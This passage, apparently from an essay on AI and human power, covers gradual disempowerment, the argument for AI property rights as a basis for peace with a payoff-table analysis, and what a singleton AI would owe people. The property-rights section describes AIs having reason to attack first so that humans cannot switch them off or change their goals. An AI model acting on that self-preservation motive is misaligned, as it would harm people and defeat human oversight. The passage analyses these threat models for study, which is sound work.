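Humans could also lose influence without any theft or fraud. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs take over these roles, companies and governments lose less by ignoring what people want. The changes can reinforce each other, for instance if companies spend their profits from AI on lobbying for laws that favor more AI.

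The argument is plausible because governments that rely on oil revenue are often less accountable to their citizens than governments that need to tax them. But the argument is conceptual, and people who can still vote could vote to keep AI profits under human control.

People could keep getting richer and still lose influence over the rules that protect them. Suppose humans own 99 percent of all wealth and AIs own 1 percent. Human wealth grows by 2 percent a year after consumption, and AI wealth grows by 20 percent. After 50 years, humans are 2.7 times as rich but own less than 3 percent of all wealth.

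### Property rights for AIs as a basis for peace

AIs can build up their own wealth only if the law allows it or they are powerful enough to do it anyway. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that the law should allow it, to keep humans safe. They propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them. Without such rights, they say, humans and AIs with conflicting goals would each have good reason to attack first. Humans would want to switch the AIs off or change their goals, and the AIs would want to make that impossible.

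Suppose peace without trade is worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and if both attack, each gets 1. Whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1. Now suppose enforceable contracts let them trade, which makes peace worth 5 to each. Neither then gains by attacking a peaceful partner, although each would still attack if it expected an attack.

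Trade keeps the peace here only while it is valuable to both sides. If AIs improve until trade with humans adds only 0.5 to what they get from peace, their total from peace is 3.5. That is less than the 4 they would get from a surprise attack, so they again have a reason to attack. The proposal therefore works best for AIs that are powerful enough to be dangerous but still need humans.

The rights could also speed up the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An AI with savings has something to lose in a war, but its savings may grow much faster than any human's. Taxes on AI wealth could slow this down, though high taxes would also make peace less attractive to the AIs.

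### What a singleton would owe to people with nothing to sell

Bargaining power matters much less under a singleton whose goals include human welfare. People would not need to sell it anything, and someone with no skills or savings could live as well as a former billionaire. Even a slight concern for humans could be enough if sparing Earth's sunlight reduces the singleton's energy supply by only half a billionth. A singleton that formed by merger might inherit such a concern from just one of the original AIs.

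If a singleton's goals don't include humans, they have no rival power to turn to and no way to replace it. Their best hope would then be that it needs their work. Thompson compares an AI that owned people outright to a rational slave owner, who would give them food, health care and education as long as this increased what they produced. People who produced nothing would not get this support.

Humans would therefore want to know a singleton's goals before it took power, but those might be very hard to check. It is easier to tell whether a powerful organization follows a simple rule. A labor inspector can find out whether a company gives its workers the breaks required by law, but nobody can show that all its decisions are best for human welfare.

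A singleton that only enforced property law would be easier to check than one that tried to make everyone happy. It would also protect Hanson's retirees even if the AIs had no use for the law. But people who owned nothing would depend on the generosity of others, as they would in a market without a singleton. To protect them, the rules would have to guarantee everyone an income or a share of the AIs' wealth. The rules would also have to define who counts as a person, because if every copy of a mind could claim an equal share, each human's share would shrink as the copies multiplied.
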